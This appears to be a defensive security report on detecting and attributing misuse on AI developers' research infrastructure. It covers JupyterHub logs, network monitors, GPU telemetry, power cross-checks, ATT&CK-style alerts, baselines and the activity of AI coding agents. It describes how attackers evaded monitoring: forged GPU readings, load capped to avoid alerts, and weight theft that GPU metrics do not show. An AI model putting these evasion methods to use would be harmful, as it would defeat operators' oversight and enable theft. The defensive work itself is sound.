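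None of these methods works when people share an account. In the forum extract, a whole product team used an account named "product". The log included the browser's address, which might distinguish someone at home from someone in the office, but two colleagues in the same office would probably look identical. JupyterHub can connect to an existing single sign-on system, so a research group has little reason to share a login.

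Shared service identities are more common and easier to overlook. If every notebook uses the same cloud credential to reach the dataset store, the store's log records every download under that credential. The hub's logs may show which 30 people were logged in, but not which of them downloaded the data. Giving each user a separate credential, preferably one that expires after a few hours, solves this. Where that is impractical, the group could at least use a separate credential for each project.

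Someone other than the owner may use a server. JupyterHub administrators can have access to users' servers, and version 5 added a feature, off by default, that lets users share theirs. A colleague's code then runs under the owner's account. The server's web log should show the colleague's name while the process records show the owner's, so analysts need both. In August 2026, JupyterHub released version 5.5.1 to fix a serious flaw in sharing. Groups that never enabled the feature were not exposed to it.

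### What the NCSA taxonomy found, and what has changed

*Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* is a short workshop paper by Phuong Cao of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. It lists mining, ransomware, theft, account takeover and the exploitation of unknown flaws, with misconfiguration as a common way in. Attackers can enter through the terminal, the file browser or untrusted cells. Cao calls the list preliminary and incomplete.

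*Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* reports that Jupyter's logging mostly tracks usability and performance problems, and does little to reveal security flaws or abuse by users. It also found no security monitoring architecture designed for Jupyter. The paper gives no measurements to support the point about logs, but it is consistent with JupyterHub's documentation, where *Interpreting common log messages* is a guide to debugging errors and outages. One of the guide's examples is a warning about a "suspected API request to not-running server", which sounds alarming but probably means that somebody left a browser tab open.

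Cao asked for the main Jupyter project to include a network monitor that could recognise malicious users posing as legitimate ones, and a tracing tool in the kernel that would log users' commands. The slides for Cao's November 2024 talk, also titled *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, still list visibility of user activity as an open question.

Network monitoring has progressed more. The paper mentions that developers of Zeek, an open-source network monitor that many research centres use, had begun to work on WebSocket traffic. Zeek 6.2 had basic WebSocket events, and Zeek 7, released in 2024, brought proper WebSocket analysis to a long-term release. Suricata, another network monitor, has a WebSocket logger in version 8.

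Zeek's new log gets one entry when a WebSocket connection opens. The entry records the time, both network addresses, the web address the browser requested, the type of browser and some technical settings. For a Jupyter kernel, the requested web address normally includes the username and the kernel identifier, so defenders can match the connection to a "Kernel started" line and from there to a process. The log still has only one entry for the connection even if a researcher runs 200 cells over it.

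Zeek can also report the size and direction of each message. This might reveal a notebook that returns far more data to the browser than usual, which a monitor would miss if it looked only for connections from the kernel to outside addresses. Recovering the code is harder. Zeek can pass the contents of messages to a script, but its documentation advises against extracting data that way except for testing, and recommends a proper analyser. Someone would have to write one for Jupyter's messages and keep it fast enough for the network. The slides from Cao's talk mention a 400-gigabit-per-second link at NCSA.

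Zeek needs unencrypted traffic to do any of this. Traffic is normally encrypted outside the proxy. Inside, it is unencrypted by default, but it never reaches the network that Zeek monitors if the hub and all notebook servers run on one machine. The method therefore suits Kubernetes and other installations that spread notebooks over several machines.

It also conflicts with good practice, since JupyterHub's *Security Overview* explains how to encrypt the internal connections as well. A group should probably encrypt them and collect the web addresses at the proxy, where the traffic is readable anyway. Many administrators place a general-purpose web server in front of JupyterHub, and that server's access log can record each request's path, the browser's IP address and the number of bytes sent.

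Recent Jupyter security work has focused on how software is developed. The Linux Foundation's *Jupyter Workshops* (2026) announced a meeting in Berkeley on 31 March 2026 to evaluate security tools for the software development process. 2i2c, which runs JupyterHubs for researchers, describes discussions of responsibility for AI-written code and of supply-chain attacks, in which attackers tamper with software before users install it, in its *Report from the Jupyter Security Working Group security tooling sprint*. This work may well prevent intrusions, but it does not give a security team a record of what users ran.

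### Semi-trusted users

JupyterHub's developers describe it as a simple server for "modestly sized groups of semi-trusted users" and say its default configuration is not suitable for untrusted ones. Researchers at the same AI developer seem to fit that description well, but at login the hub cannot distinguish a researcher from an untrusted intruder who has stolen that researcher's password.

By default, all users' servers share one web domain, so a browser treats them as a single website and relaxes the protections that normally separate sites. In some circumstances, a page from one user's server can send requests with the permissions of another user who opens it. Logs would then name the user who opened the page. JupyterHub has several partial defences against this, but it guarantees protection between users only if administrators give each user a separate subdomain. A group that wants to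 rely on usernames in its web logs should use separate subdomains.

This type of flaw is also common in Jupyter's history. Jiang and colleagues searched 40,962 code changes in 156 Jupyter repositories and found 62 related to security. Of these, 19 repaired failures of a protection mechanism, including 14 that dealt with forged requests between websites. Another 17 concerned access control. Some of the remaining changes relaxed security settings to make Jupyter easier for single users, which is reasonable on a laptop but risky on a shared server. They conclude that notebook infrastructure is not intended for security-critical settings. An AI developer is using notebooks in such a setting if it keeps model weights or unpublished methods within their reach.

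How far defenders can trust the notebook server's logs also depends on who controls its environment. According to JupyterHub, users who can choose their server's container image can disable all security inside it, which would include any logging. Administrators can offer a fixed list of images and prevent users from changing the server's packages and settings. If the kernel has a separate environment, they needn't restrict the packages there, where researchers do most of their customising. Records from the hub, the proxy and the host's sensor are safer still, because users' code normally has no access to them.

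The connection between server and kernel needs a similar check. Its messages are unencrypted even when JupyterHub's internal encryption is on, and other users on the same machine may be able to listen to them. JupyterHub recommends a setting that replaces the network connection with local sockets, which only the owner can open.

### San Diego's alternative

Some computing centres avoid a central hub. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) does not allow JupyterHub to run as root on its login nodes, the machines through which users enter a supercomputer, because the hub would need access to users' home directories and the centre has thousands of accounts (Thomas, Kandes et al., 2025, *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks*). With LocalProcessSpawner, the hub needs root rights to start processes under other people's accounts. An intruder who took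 control of the hub could therefore act as any user, and the process records would show that user's account.

After the hub was banned, users started notebooks from the command line, usually with the default settings, which sent everything over unencrypted connections. Anyone who intercepted a notebook's address and password could use the owner's account, and SDSC regards a notebook as "a backdoor into the user's account". SDSC tried to teach safer methods, but found that users kept choosing the easy one.

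It therefore built Satellite, a service that makes the safer method easy. The paper dates from 2025, but Satellite has been in use since autumn 2020. A user logs in to the supercomputer and runs a script that requests a token from Satellite, prints a unique web address and submits the notebook as a batch job. When the job starts on a compute node, it returns the token to Satellite along with the notebook's port number. Satellite then connects the web address to the notebook and removes the connection after a set time, which can't exceed the maximum length of a batch job. Encryption protects the traffic between the user's browser and Satellite. Each notebook has its own subdomain, and Satellite accepts token requests only from inside the cluster.

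Thomas and colleagues present Satellite as a way to secure notebooks and do not discuss detection, but the design probably also helps with attribution. Each notebook is a job that a user submitted from her own login, so the scheduler's records can link a compute node and time period to one account. The web traffic between Satellite and the notebook crosses an internal network unencrypted, so Zeek could read it there. SDSC accepts the lack of encryption because the same network already carries users' home directories unencrypted, but an AI developer with valuable code in those directories may not want to accept it.

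JupyterHub checks each request against a named login, whereas Satellite relies on the secret address and the notebook's own password. If a user pastes the address and password into a group chat, Satellite's log may show an unfamiliar network address but no other user's name. Once a notebook is running, its cells execute inside a Python process, as they do on JupyterHub, which leaves the same gap in the process records.

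For a developer with a few dozen researchers, a central hub with single sign-on is probably still the better choice, if it runs on a machine that people don't log in to for other work. BatchSpawner can give the hub some of Satellite's advantages by starting notebooks as jobs under users' own accounts. With DockerSpawner, the hub doesn't need to run as root, but whoever controls Docker can usually gain root on that machine, so the hub would still be one of the most important machines to monitor.

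## Can GPU readings be trusted to reveal misuse?

Endpoint sensors can identify which process is using a GPU but not what the GPU is computing, so operators rely on the card's own readings, mainly utilisation, temperature and power, to detect misuse. In October 2026, attackers falsified all three readings on a machine they were using to mine cryptocurrency.

Undetected GPU work can compromise the host as well as waste electricity. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack on a workstation GPU's memory that gave the attacker root access to the host.

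### How the readings reach an operator

Programs on the host usually request GPU readings through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which gets them from the driver. The command nvidia-smi, which researchers run to see whether a card is free, displays readings from this library. On a larger fleet, each machine runs an exporter, a small service that publishes the readings for a central system to collect. NVIDIA's own exporter, DCGM Exporter, publishes temperature, utilisation, memory use, power consumption and errors over HTTP, typically on port 9400 (Markovic, 2026, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*).

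Several tools can repeat the same measurement. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization* returns the utilisation "as given by nvidia-smi", according to its manual page, and DCGM takes many of its readings from NVML, the library nvidia-smi uses. A researcher who checks nvidia-smi, PyTorch and the team's dashboard may have consulted the same library three times, in which case agreement among them is no evidence that the figure is right.

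The GPU utilisation figure is also crude. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel was running. A kernel here is a function that runs on the GPU, not the Linux kernel or a notebook kernel. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. A function that runs continuously on a tenth of the card's processing units gives a reading of 100%, while one that uses the whole card for half of each period gives 50%. A reading of 100% all night can come from either a training run or a miner.

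NVML can report utilisation by process, which helps more with attribution. NVIDIA's *nvmlProcessUtilizationSample_t Struct Reference* (2025) lists a process ID, a time, and figures for computing, memory, and video encoding and decoding in each sample. On a shared GPU machine, an analyst can look up the process ID in the host's records and find the account that ran it, but the sample does not show what the process was computing.

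### What SANSAR showed the defenders

Elastic Security Labs, the security company Elastic's research group, observed the October attack and named its main tool SANSAR. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports that the attackers entered through an exposed job service of Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. They submitted jobs that ran nvidia-smi and sent the list of GPUs to an outside server. Another job gave them a remote shell, and they added their own SSH key to the account. After obtaining root, they installed CPU and GPU miners, a kernel module that hid selected processes and files, and an altered NVML.

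From then on, an administrator who ran nvidia-smi would have seen GPUs at 0% utilisation and 36 to 46 °C, each drawing 100 to 200 watts. The altered library also filtered the list of processes. Few people investigate a machine that looks idle.

The false readings were not fully consistent with each other. Many GPUs draw well under 100 watts when idle, so 0% utilisation at 150 watts for hours would be odd, though not proof of forgery, because a large card with a model loaded in its memory may draw about 100 watts while idle. A better test is to compare the readings with those from the same card on a night when it was known to be idle. SANSAR also chose its temperatures and power figures at random, whereas a real card warms gradually as its power rises. A monitoring system could flag readings that don't show this relation, but all these checks would catch only a careless forgery.

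Records from before the attackers had root are more dependable. The Ray jobs, the remote shell and the new SSH key all came earlier, when a sensor that forwards events to a central store could still have reported them. The hidden kernel module came later and is harder to use as a warning on research machines. The attackers installed it through DKMS, which rebuilds Linux kernel modules and which many administrators also use for NVIDIA's driver. A rule that flags every new module would raise an alert at each driver update, so defenders need a list of the modules they expect on each machine.

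### ShadowRay 2.0 and the 60% limit

Attackers had also got in through Ray a year earlier. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a mining campaign they investigated for the security company Oligo. Anyone who could reach the affected Ray servers' job service could submit a job without logging in. Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a flaw, because they intend Ray only for strictly controlled networks. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, although some were decoys.

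The attackers' program counted the available processors and requested 60% of them, which Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret as an attempt to avoid notice. An alert set at 90% processor load would miss a machine held at 60%. But the attackers did not keep to that limit. Several clusters ran at 99%, and in one cluster of more than a thousand machines, about 60% of the machines ran at full load. If the others were idle, the cluster's average would have been an unremarkable 60%, but per-machine graphs would have shown hundreds of machines at full load. Operators who watch only averages can add per-machine graphs without new equipment.

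The evidence on GPUs is more limited. Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU utilisation on a machine where 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied, and Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a miner was running there in a subprocess that Ray's figure did not include. An idle notebook with a model loaded produces the same two readings. Ray's job history was much better evidence because it contained the attackers' commands, including remote shells, one of which stayed open for 22 hours.

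Oligo's account of the hidden GPU use does not involve an altered NVIDIA library, so comparing Ray's dashboard with nvidia-smi might have exposed the miner in 2025. Against SANSAR, the same comparison would have failed because both readings would have been zero.

### Monitoring that outsiders can crash

GPU readings can also stop arriving. On 28 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in DCGM Exporter that lets outsiders crash it by sending many requests to its debugging pages at once. In October, Markovic reported how the security company Lava had found the flaw. Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May and found more than 2,000 servers that published their GPU readings without a password or encryption. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and reported over 12,000 GPUs, which Lava valued at about $100 million.

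About a quarter of the servers also exposed the debugging pages. Lava first blamed the operators, then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official container. An operator who followed the standard installation could still have been exposed if outsiders could reach the port.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), from the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and mentions disclosure of information as well as loss of service. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no exploitation when NVIDIA published the flaw. Even without a crash, strangers could use the open readings to see which GPUs a server had and how busy they were, which would help a miner looking for idle hardware.

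A crashed exporter leaves a gap in the data, which a dashboard may hide by repeating the last value. Prometheus, a common system for collecting GPU readings, records each failed collection, so a team can set an alert for those failures. The team should also allow only the collecting server to reach the exporter's port, 9400.

AMD disclosed a different flaw in its own exporter that could let a remote attacker change the GPU's configuration without logging in. Only the Debian package was affected, and AMD considers the practical risk much lower in data centres with strict network controls. Still, a service meant to report readings should not have permission to change settings, and administrators can check their own machines for this permission.

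### Comparing host readings with other measurements

An intruder with root can alter any GPU reading the host reports, but altering every record of the same work is harder. The host's readings are therefore worth comparing with three other sources.

| Source | What it shows | Who could falsify it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU readings on the host | Utilisation, temperature and power of each GPU | Anyone with root on the host | One altered library can affect many tools |
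| Scheduler records | Which user reserved which GPU, and when | Whoever controls the scheduler | Omit work that people start by hand |
| The server's management controller | Power of the whole server, often some temperatures | Whoever controls the controller | May not separate the GPUs from the rest |
| Rack power meter | Power at each outlet, or for the whole rack | Whoever controls the meter | May combine several servers |

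The management controller is a small separate computer inside a server, with its own network connection, and it keeps working when Linux is shut down. But someone with root access on the host can often change the controller's settings through an internal connection. A rack meter has no such connection to the host, so it is the hardest of the four for an intruder on that machine to reach.

Suppose a server has eight GPUs with a limit of 400 watts each. Assume that each draws 60 watts when idle and 350 when mining, and that the rest of the server draws 600 watts when the GPUs are idle and 800 when they are busy, mainly because the fans run faster. These are plausible figures, not measurements from the SANSAR case. One night the scheduler lists no jobs on the server between 01:00 and 05:00. If the GPUs really were idle, the server would draw

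8 × 60 + 600 = 1,080 watts.

The falsified readings allow for more than that, since SANSAR reported up to 200 watts for each GPU. Even if all eight stood at that maximum, the total would be

8 × 200 + 600 = 2,200 watts.

With miners on all eight GPUs, the meter would show

8 × 350 + 800 = 3,600 watts.

The gap of at least 1,400 watts is far too large to be a meter error. Over the four hours, the server would use about 10 kilowatt-hours more than an idle one.

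High power draw with no scheduled job is weaker evidence of misuse than high power draw while the host reports idle GPUs. In the first case, a researcher may have started a script by hand, which happens constantly on GPU development machines. The second case has fewer innocent explanations, such as heavy work on the CPUs or a faulty sensor. On a machine without a scheduler, the only available check is to compare power draw with the host's GPU readings.

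Smaller thefts of computing time are much harder to find this way. If seven GPUs are training a model and an intruder mines on the eighth at 200 watts, the mining adds 140 watts to a server that already draws about 3,300. The training job's consumption may vary by more than that from minute to minute. On a meter that covers four such servers, the addition is about 1%. The falsified readings would not look wrong either, because 200 watts is within the range that SANSAR displayed. If the intruder mines on a GPU that is already training, total power may hardly rise, because the card was already close to its limit. The researcher might be the first to notice, when a job that normally takes six hours takes nine.

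The comparison is therefore most useful at night and at weekends, on servers that should be idle. An alert set at 500 watts above idle would catch mining on two of the example's eight GPUs, which adds 2 × 290 = 580 watts, but not on one. A team should collect a few weeks of normal readings before it chooses a threshold. It should also synchronise the clocks of the meter and the scheduler, or jobs will look suspicious because they appear to start a few minutes early. Workstations under desks usually have neither a management controller nor a metered outlet. A plug-in meter would provide the readings, but it is probably worth the trouble only for machines with several expensive cards.

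Scheduler records might not have exposed the misuse in either Ray case, because the attackers submitted their work as jobs and the job list would have accounted for at least part of the load. In ShadowRay 2.0, the attackers' program even requested the processors it was going to use, so comparing load with reservations would have found no discrepancy. Someone also has to check who submitted each job, but Ray did not require a login. Putting an authenticated proxy in front of Ray, as Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend, restricts access and lets a group identify the submitter.

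### Why utilisation does not reveal theft

All of these comparisons look for stolen computing time, which most of the known cases involve, but copying data uses hardly any. An intruder's program can steal a file of model weights by reading it from a disk and sending it over the network, without using the GPU. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes 140 × 8 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes, and accurate readings of GPU utilisation can stay at 0% throughout.

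Copying weights out of GPU memory may not raise the utilisation figure, because that figure measures the time functions spend running on the card, and a plain copy need not run one. NVML's separate memory figure, which measures the time spent reading or writing GPU memory, might rise for a few seconds, but a training job that saves its model every hour would cause the same rise each time.

The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers stole database credentials from configuration files and from the settings of running jobs. On one server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers could also reach a network drive holding a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. A power meter would not have detected anyone reading the credentials or the archive. A developer more concerned about its weights and methods than its electricity bill should log access to the files that hold them, and the volume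 of outgoing traffic, before it buys meters.

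## Which ordinary research habits look like an attack?

Logs of weight-file access and outgoing traffic will also capture ordinary research, because researchers read these files and send them elsewhere every day. Analysts usually label suspicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October version of the part that covers company systems. Many detection rules carry the number of the technique they detect, such as T1105 for bringing tools in from outside. The catalogue classifies actions regardless of their purpose, so much of a researcher's routine work matches techniques listed in it.

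| Habit | Technique it resembles | Usual alert | What differs in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing packages from new addresses | Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) | A package installer starts a download program | The downloaded file reads credentials or keeps running after the installation |
| Running unfamiliar code | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | A downloaded script goes straight to a shell | The script adds a login key or a start-up entry that the tool does not need |
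| Loading model files that can execute code | User Execution (T1204) | Python starts a shell; often no alert | Loading opens files or connections unrelated to the model |
| Opening tunnels | IDE Tunneling (T1219.001), Protocol Tunneling (T1572) | A connection to a tunnel provider | The tunnel belongs to an account that isn't the researcher's |
| Starting remote jobs | Remote Services: SSH (T1021.004) | One account logs in to many machines within minutes | The logins reach machines outside the researcher's projects |
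| Compiling programs | Compile After Delivery (T1027.004) | A compiler starts soon after a download | The source code belongs to no known project |
| Compressing results | Archive Collected Data (T1560) | A large archive appears in a temporary folder | The archive holds files from several people's directories |
| Copying terabytes | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Outgoing traffic far above the average | The receiving storage account isn't the developer's |

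Some of the usual alerts don't suit research machines. Code editors such as Visual Studio Code can open a tunnel through which a researcher works on a GPU machine from home. According to MITRE's *Remote Access Tools* (2025), an attacker can control a machine through such a tunnel with a GitHub account, and can set the editor to reconnect at every start. MITRE's *Software Extensions* suggests looking for an editor that starts on a "non-developer endpoint or server". Many developers share a GPU development server, so this condition would flag all of them or, if the team lists the server as a developer's machine, none of them. The rule in Elastic's *Attempt to Establish VScode Remote Tunnel* covers only Windows, so a team that relies on it will get no alert when someone opens a tunnel on Linux.

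Compiling code can also look like an attack. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* lists two groups, Rocke and Sea Turtle, that compiled their tools on victims' machines with GCC, the standard Linux compiler. Preventive controls can't easily stop this because it uses a normal feature of the system. On a research machine, GCC runs many times a day, and PyTorch may start it without the researcher knowing.

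### Constant downloads

Researchers use software from many sources. *LooseLeaf* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) examined 5,004 AI notebooks from GitHub and the competition site Kaggle and found 717 different packages. PyTorch appeared in 71% of the cells that use a GPU, but 53.5% of those cells used at least one package outside the 12 most common. If a security team approved only those 12, more than half of the cells would need an exception.

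The broadest detection rules flag any use of curl or wget, the usual Linux download programs. *Detection*, from the log-search software company Splunk, includes such a rule and recommends tuning it. MITRE's *Detect Ingress Tool Transfers via Behavioral Chain* (2025) is more selective, flagging cases where an unusual program connects to an outside address and a new file then appears. The table compares two installations of an unfamiliar package, one harmless and one malicious.

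| Record | Harmless package | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Process start | A shell starts the installer pip, with a new web address | The same |
| Connection | pip downloads 40 megabytes from that address | The same |
| Child process | The package's installation script starts curl | The same |
| Second connection | curl contacts another new address | The same |
| New file | A prebuilt GPU library | A program |
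| Next event | The researcher's training script loads the library | The program opens her cloud token and connects to an outside address |

The records in both columns complete MITRE's chain. The addresses don't help much, because both are new to the organisation. Red Canary, a security company, advises analysts to look at command lines as well as program names. That helps with many downloads, but here both command lines show curl saving a file from a web address. The new file's name and type may raise suspicion. The first clear difference comes when the program opens the token, which a rule on sensitive files would catch.

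A team can reduce connections to new addresses by running an internal mirror, a server that downloads packages once and serves them to everyone. Direct downloads from elsewhere then stand out. The mirror can still deliver a malicious package, so the team still needs the rule on sensitive files.

### Arbitrary code execution

Elastic's *File Downloaded by Curl/Wget and Piped to Interpreter* describes a Linux detection rule for scripts that are downloaded and passed directly to an interpreter. Elastic rates it medium severity, with a risk score of 47. The official installation instructions for the programming language Rust and for uv, a popular Python package manager, tell users to run scripts this way, so the alert on a research machine will often come from someone installing software as instructed.

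Model files are harder to monitor because they can run code without a visible command. Suppose a researcher tries a model that a stranger has published as a pickle file, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. Whether the file is harmless or malicious, a sensor that collects file and network events records the same sequence at first:

1. Her notebook kernel, which has been running since the morning, connects to a model-sharing site and receives 8 gigabytes.
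2. The kernel writes the file to her cache folder.
3. It opens the file again to load it.
4. It opens several Python modules that the file's instructions call for.

In the harmless case, the instructions rebuild the model's layers in memory. PyTorch may then start GCC to compile a small helper for the GPU. In the malicious case, the instructions might open her SSH key and connect to an unfamiliar address. Both of these actions can happen inside the notebook kernel without starting a new process, so an analyst who has only process records might find the harmless file more suspicious.

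Installing a package from a notebook cell starts a shell, which a malicious file may also do. A detection rule should therefore check the shell's arguments. For an installation, these normally name the installer and the package.

Changing the habit is easier here than improving the rule. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked arbitrary code from running when it loads a file. The safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of them. If a group uses both, few models will still need to run their own code. Researchers can open those in a container that has no access to keys or tokens, where an attempt to read a key would fail and leave a record.

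### Bulk data movement

On a Friday evening, a researcher sends 3 terabytes of saved models to her employer's cloud storage over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. On another evening, an intruder who has taken over her account sends a 140-gigabyte weight file to the same cloud provider at the same connection speed.

| Record | Harmless copy | Malicious copy |
|---|---|---|
| File access | Her account reads 3 terabytes of saved models | Her account reads one weight file |
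| Archive | A program packs many files into one | A program packs the weights with their settings |
| Process | The provider's upload tool | The same |
| Destination address | The provider's storage service | The same |
| Duration | 6 hours and 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Storage account | Her employer's | The intruder's |

The destination storage account is the only clear sign of theft, and many records omit it. Network monitoring shows only the provider's address and encrypted traffic. The upload tool's command line normally includes the storage location, but an upload from inside a notebook kernel has no command line of its own. The company's cloud log will list the 3 terabytes that arrived in its storage but not the 140 gigabytes sent elsewhere. Comparing outgoing traffic with those arrivals would reveal the difference.

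The researcher's harmless copy is about 21 times larger than the intruder's, so an alert for transfers above one terabyte would flag the researcher and miss the intruder.

An archive is useful evidence of an attack mainly when its contents are unusual for the person who made it. Researchers pack files constantly, because one archive transfers much faster than a million small images. Some attackers also archive the data they collect. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for using its Claude models in cyber operations. Of these, 55.9% were used to seek help with collecting data from a local machine. Archiving collected data was three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than among the rest of the sample. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail to classify, so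 these shares may not hold for attackers in general.

### Normal notebook sessions in numbers

A security team could learn each researcher's habits and flag departures from them, instead of looking for suspicious actions. This per-user baseline works only if people behave consistently enough.

*Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* followed 20 students and professionals for more than 100 hours while they solved set tasks. They ran cells 9,207 times, roughly once every 40 seconds. In 39% of cases, they then ran the same cell again, and more than a fifth of these repeats followed an error message. A burst of failed attempts in a notebook usually means that someone is fixing a mistake, whereas on an office server it might suggest that an intruder is probing the system. The participants were competing for a place on a leaderboard, so they may have worked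 faster than researchers do on an ordinary day.

*NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed real work over a much longer period, using three months of a trace from Adobe's AI platform from the summer of 2021.

| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Training tasks that took 2 minutes or less | 50% |
| Training tasks that took 17 minutes or less | 90% |
| Duration exceeded by the longest 1% of tasks | About 3 hours |
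| Median gap between tasks in one session | 5 minutes |
| Share of the time that reserved GPUs were idle | More than 81% |
| Sessions that used their GPUs at most 5% of the time | About 75% |

The trace has one reading every 15 seconds, so it can't show how short the shortest tasks were. Wu and colleagues studied individual cells and found that the median GPU cell ran for about eight seconds, with run times ranging from milliseconds to hours. A normal session is therefore open for a long time and mostly idle, with short bursts of work and an occasional job that runs all afternoon. Ten minutes of intruder activity after an idle hour would fit this pattern well.

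Researchers also work in an irregular order. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) cites a finding that about 36% of notebooks on GitHub had not been run in linear order. In the user study for *Tidynote* (2026), a redesigned notebook, every participant ran cells out of order.

This is a problem for an old proposal to recognise intruders on research computers by the sequence of their commands. The proposal came from *NVision-PA*, a 2006 study of computing clusters, which accepted that file transfers and compiling were normal there. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a modern sequence model as part of a larger detection system. When added unchanged, the model produced 1,425 false positives a day before triage, and the recommended configuration leaves it out. The test did not include notebooks, where sequences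 are probably even less predictable.

Volume baselines did better in the same study. Separate baselines for each account, database table and hour of the day detected 29 of 39 data thefts without adding false positives. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on nightly backups. Backups start at the same time every night, but a training job uploads its results whenever it finishes, so the hour will predict fewer of a researcher's large transfers.

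A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a researcher uploads about 2 gigabytes a day, give or take one, and the alert threshold is three standard deviations above her average over the past 14 days. The threshold is then

2 + 3 × 1 = 5 gigabytes.

On the day she uploads a finished project of 600 gigabytes, she triggers a false alert. If the system then includes that day in her history, her average rises to about 45 gigabytes and the standard deviation to 154. The new threshold is

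45 + 3 × 154 ≈ 507 gigabytes.

For the next two weeks, the theft of a 140-gigabyte weight file would not raise an alert. Using the median instead of the average would keep the threshold low, but every finished project would trigger another false alert.

*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes two partial remedies. Its detector also learns from a user's previous 14 days, but it adjusts her baseline towards the average of her peer group and leaves out days it has already flagged. Leaving out flagged days prevents an attack from becoming part of the baseline. It also prevents the detector from learning that the week before a conference deadline is busy, so it may flag the same researcher before every deadline. The peer group adjustment helps if her colleagues have the same deadline, but less so if she is the only person in the group who trains large models.

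A baseline of normal activity may be more stable for a machine or dataset than for a person. Researchers may each use a weight file differently, but if only three accounts have read it this year, a read by a fourth is worth checking with a phone call.

### How exemptions become permanent

When harmless activity keeps raising alerts, analysts usually exempt it. Vendors expect this, and Splunk's rule for downloaded scripts includes an empty filter that customers can fill with results to exclude. MITRE's detection for downloads has an adjustable list of trusted parent programs, such as Chrome's updater.

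Elastic's *Curl or Wget Egress Network Connection via LoLBin* warns that package installers, including pip and npm, may legitimately run scripts that call curl or wget. A team tired of these alerts may exempt every download that pip starts. This is the most natural exemption on a research machine, but it is risky because a malicious package also runs its script through pip. The exemption therefore hides both legitimate and malicious downloads, and the drop in alerts looks like an improvement.

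After that, nothing reminds the team that the exemption exists, because people complain about noisy rules but not about rules that have stopped working. Meanwhile the exempted activity can change. A team might exempt a scratch folder because it holds only images, and a year later researchers are cloning code into it and running programs there. Exempting the Python program also exempts every notebook on the machine, because notebooks run inside Python processes. If the team exempts a whole research group from night-time login alerts before a deadline, the exemption may also cover people who join the group later and anyone who steals a member's password.

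The fix is to exempt a combination of details instead of one. Downloads by pip from two named mirrors can go without an alert, while downloads from any other address still raise one. The system should still record the exempted events. Once a month, each filter's owner can count the events the filter suppressed and read 20 of them at random. A sudden rise in the count, or an unfamiliar program in the sample, is a reason to review the exemption.

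### AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model runs commands and edits files to carry out tasks, usually under the researcher's own account. AI developers use agents more heavily than almost anyone. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, and found that almost all of OpenAI's active workers used it each week. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much text and code with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. Across all users in the study, more than 10% ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI isn't a typical company, as Johnston and colleagues point out, but other AI developers probably resemble it more than most companies do.

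Agents leave far more process records than notebooks do. *AgentCgroup* (2026) explains that each action an agent takes starts separate processes, from a simple file read to a compiler that may need gigabytes of memory. Analysts can therefore see much of an agent's work in records that would show only "python" for a notebook, but they also have many more records to read.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in their own research. On average, an agent made 10.8 tool calls (commands, file reads, edits and the like) and took 4.3 minutes per request, or about 2.5 calls a minute. At that rate, a researcher who keeps three agents busy would generate around 450 calls an hour under her name. The notebook users in the earlier study ran fewer than 100 cells an hour, and most of those cells would not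 have started a program.

A detector whose baseline comes from a quiet week will flag the next large task as an attack, because the number of calls varies widely around the average. Half of the requests needed no more than two calls, but one in a hundred needed at least 113. The median session had 25 calls, and the busiest 1% of sessions had at least 1,438 each.

Agents also make the time of day weaker evidence, because they can keep working after the researcher has gone home. It is less clear how often they do. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that most of Claude Code's turns were short and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. Users interrupted the agent in up to 5.2% of turns, which means many of them were watching. These figures date from April, and people have since begun to delegate longer tasks. A burst of commands at 3 a.m. still needs an explanation,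 such as a task the researcher scheduled the evening before.

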